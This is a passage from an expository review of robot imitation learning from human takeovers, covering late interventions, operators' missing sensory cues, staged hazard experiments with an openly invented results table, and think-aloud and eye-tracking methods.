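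People's corrections in the study were also worse than the actions of a well-trained policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a takeover as a hint about what to try. Their method adds a reward for the person's actions but stops that reward from spreading to the actions that led to the takeover, because otherwise the robot could learn to get into trouble. *ROVE* (2026) similarly treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples.

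Takeovers can also come too late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise a simulated car. The supervisors sometimes did not react in time, or saw a mistake developing but waited to see if the car would recover. A late takeover may show how to avoid hitting a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the road.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of late intervention on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the expert and varying only how late it stepped in. With the same amount of expert data, the retrained policy scored 4,165 after short delays, 3,714 after medium ones and 3,343 after long ones. In Sirius, a supervisor who took five seconds to react would leave three seconds of the mistake in the training data as ordinary robot behaviour.

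Takeovers that never happen are the hardest cases to notice. A supervisor who has only the robot's camera feed cannot hear a voice behind a door, and so will not take over because of it. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. Such a fall is good evidence of progress when the supervisor can see every kind of failure. But interventions would also fall if supervisors grew bored, trusted the robot too much, or moved from the shop floor to a remote screen.

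### Two groups of operators, the same scenes

A more direct test is to vary what the operators can sense. Researchers stage a set of scenes, using recorded voices and dummy hands so that nobody is at risk. One group of operators gets the usual inputs, such as sound, a wide view and force feedback. A second group gets only the inputs the policy gets. They then run the policy in the same scenes. Because the researchers placed the hazards, they know when holding back was right, even if nothing went wrong.

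The table gives invented results, with 100 trials in each cell. The numbers are the trials in which the operator or policy held back.

| Scene | Operators with every channel | Operators with the policy's inputs | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice behind a closed door | 94 | 11 | 9 |
| Hand in front of the shelf, in view | 96 | 93 | 12 |
| No hazard | 6 | 10 | 8 |

At the closed door, only the operators who could hear held back, so the reason to wait was something they heard. More training on the same inputs would not teach the policy to wait there. At the shelf, both groups held back, showing that the policy's images contained enough information for a person to know to wait. The policy went ahead anyway, so the developer should look for a fault in training, such as causal confusion or a filter that deleted the waits.

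Scenes without a hazard are necessary because operators who know they cannot hear may become cautious everywhere. Suppose the second group held back at 70 of the 100 doors with a voice and at 68 of 100 similar doors without one. From the first figure alone, they would seem to have detected most of the people, but they were mostly guessing, since they held back almost as often when there was no voice.

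The second group's inputs must also closely match the policy's. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the cameras record up to 1,056 by 1,280 pixels, but the policy receives images of 224 by 224. An operator watching the original video might see a hand that is only a smudge in the policy's images. Timing matters too. The simulated policy of Fan and colleagues made a new decision only every 0.8 seconds, so an operator who could stop at any moment might avoid a collision simply by reacting sooner.

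Operators who see only the robot's sensor data still have knowledge that the policy may lack, such as that a small shoe beside a shelf may mean a child is behind it. Because the operator and the policy have the same inputs, a missing sensor can't explain the policy's failure at the shelf, but the failure doesn't identify what went wrong in training. Retraining the policy with the deleted pauses restored would test whether deleting them contributed.

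If sound, touch and a wide view are all missing, researchers can restore them to the second group one at a time. They should also remove them from the first group one at a time, because two channels may carry the same warning. For example, an operator might hear a forklift or see its reflection in a window, so removing just one cue would change nothing. The timing should vary between trials, as in the sound tests of Nie and colleagues, so that operators can't learn when to expect a hazard.

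A hundred trials from five operators are also weaker evidence than a hundred trials each run by a different person. If one of the five is unusually timid, that person accounts for a fifth of the results.

### Studies that take a channel away

No published study appears to have run this comparison to measure restraint. The closest is *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), whose goal was to help robots cope with unfamiliar tasks. Experts steered a real robot arm to push shaped pegs into matching holes. Some experts had a normal camera view, while software hid the hole's shape from others. The log stored the full images in both cases.

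When the hole was hidden from the experts, they took between 21 and 183 per cent more steps on the five shapes used for training, because they had to feel their way in. This searching was useful for the policies to copy. The table shows how often policies trained on only a square and a star succeeded with two new shapes.

| Experts' view during demonstrations | Plus-shaped peg | Elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|
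| Normal | 20% | 17% |
| Hole hidden | 100% | 96% |

The experiment involved no hazards and did not measure stopping, but it suggests another use for operators with limited senses. Operators who cannot hear could show a robot without a microphone how to open a closed door slightly and look, a precaution that operators who can hear never need to take. Restricting operators too much can make their demonstrations less useful, however. When Zisselman and colleagues covered the images with heavy noise instead, experts completed only 58 per cent of the insertions, and the policy trained on those demonstrations did much worse than one trained with the hole hidden.

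Studies of remote supervision also compare sensory channels, but they usually don't measure how operators respond to a hazard. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) had 18 people monitor a ground vehicle and a drone through vision, touch or both. Participants rated their awareness higher whenever they had touch signals, and their workload was no heavier. People who feel more aware may not stop more often when they should, so a test of restraint would also have to record stops. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites earlier findings that people watching a video feed are poor at judging where they are and identifying objects.

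Experiments on policies isolate the effect of a sensor more cleanly. Fan and colleagues' full model succeeded 94 per cent of the time on the simulated task of waiting for an alarm, compared with 70 per cent without sound. In *From Instruction to Event* (2026), a robot that navigated by sound succeeded 81 per cent of the time, while versions with no information about the target's location always failed. *Audio-VLA* (2025) found that a model without sound did worse at tasks such as wiping and scooping, where contact noise reveals friction and weight. That noise might also help a robot learn when to stop pushing.

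These experiments measure how much a sensor helps the policy, but none tests whether operators used the same cue to hold back. A developer needs both results before buying microphones, because whether operators relied on sound doesn't determine whether the policy benefits from it.

### Asking operators and following their eyes

Operators can also say why they stopped. In a think-aloud protocol, they describe what they notice as they work, or while watching a recording afterwards. This could reveal a cue researchers had not considered, such as a change in the sound of a motor.

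Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that such reports are useful. After each takeover, they asked the expert to rate its lateness on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or was unavoidable. Their method used the ratings to work out which earlier actions to avoid. On a simulated motorway, 34 per cent of runs ended in a crash or another serious driving error, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary learning from takeovers. When the researchers replaced the ratings with preset values, the figure rose to 58 per cent. The ratings therefore contained useful information, though nobody checked them against measured delays.

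Operators can probably judge how late they acted more easily than they can explain why they acted. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. An operator who stopped because of a faint noise might likewise attribute the stop to something visible that seems a more sensible reason. Operators who describe their thoughts while steering may also steer more slowly, so researchers should compare them with others who work in silence.

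Eye tracking can suggest why operators stopped without relying on their own account. If they look at a hand just before they stop, the hand is a plausible reason, and if they stop without looking near a hazard, they may have heard something. But people can look at an object without noticing it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans that 24 radiologists were searching for signs of cancer. Twenty missed it, though most of them had looked straight at it.

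Both kinds of evidence are most useful for suggesting explanations to test. If operators say they stopped because of a beep, researchers can repeat the scene without the beep. If the operators still stop, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

### Hazards nobody stages

A staged test covers only the hazards that its designers think of. For example, a team that forgets that operators can hear will stage only visible hazards. Both groups of operators will then behave alike, and the team may conclude that the policy's sensors are sufficient. The matched-case test from the hospital study can reveal a cue that nobody has thought of, but only if the cue affected enough recorded decisions.

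Designers can widen the set of scenes by drawing on past takeovers, near misses and operators' explanations. They will still struggle to include decisions made before an operator arrives. For example, a test that begins with the robot running would miss the shop manager's decision to keep it switched off after school. Researchers would have to interview the manager, or describe different days and ask which ones the robot should run on.

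Operators in a test may also be more alert than they are at work. If every third scene contains a hazard, they will soon start looking for one. Making hazards rarer would help, but if only one trial in 50 contained a hazard, each group would need 5,000 trials to encounter 100 of them. Even that rate is far higher than the rate at which most shop robots are likely to encounter a child behind a shelf.
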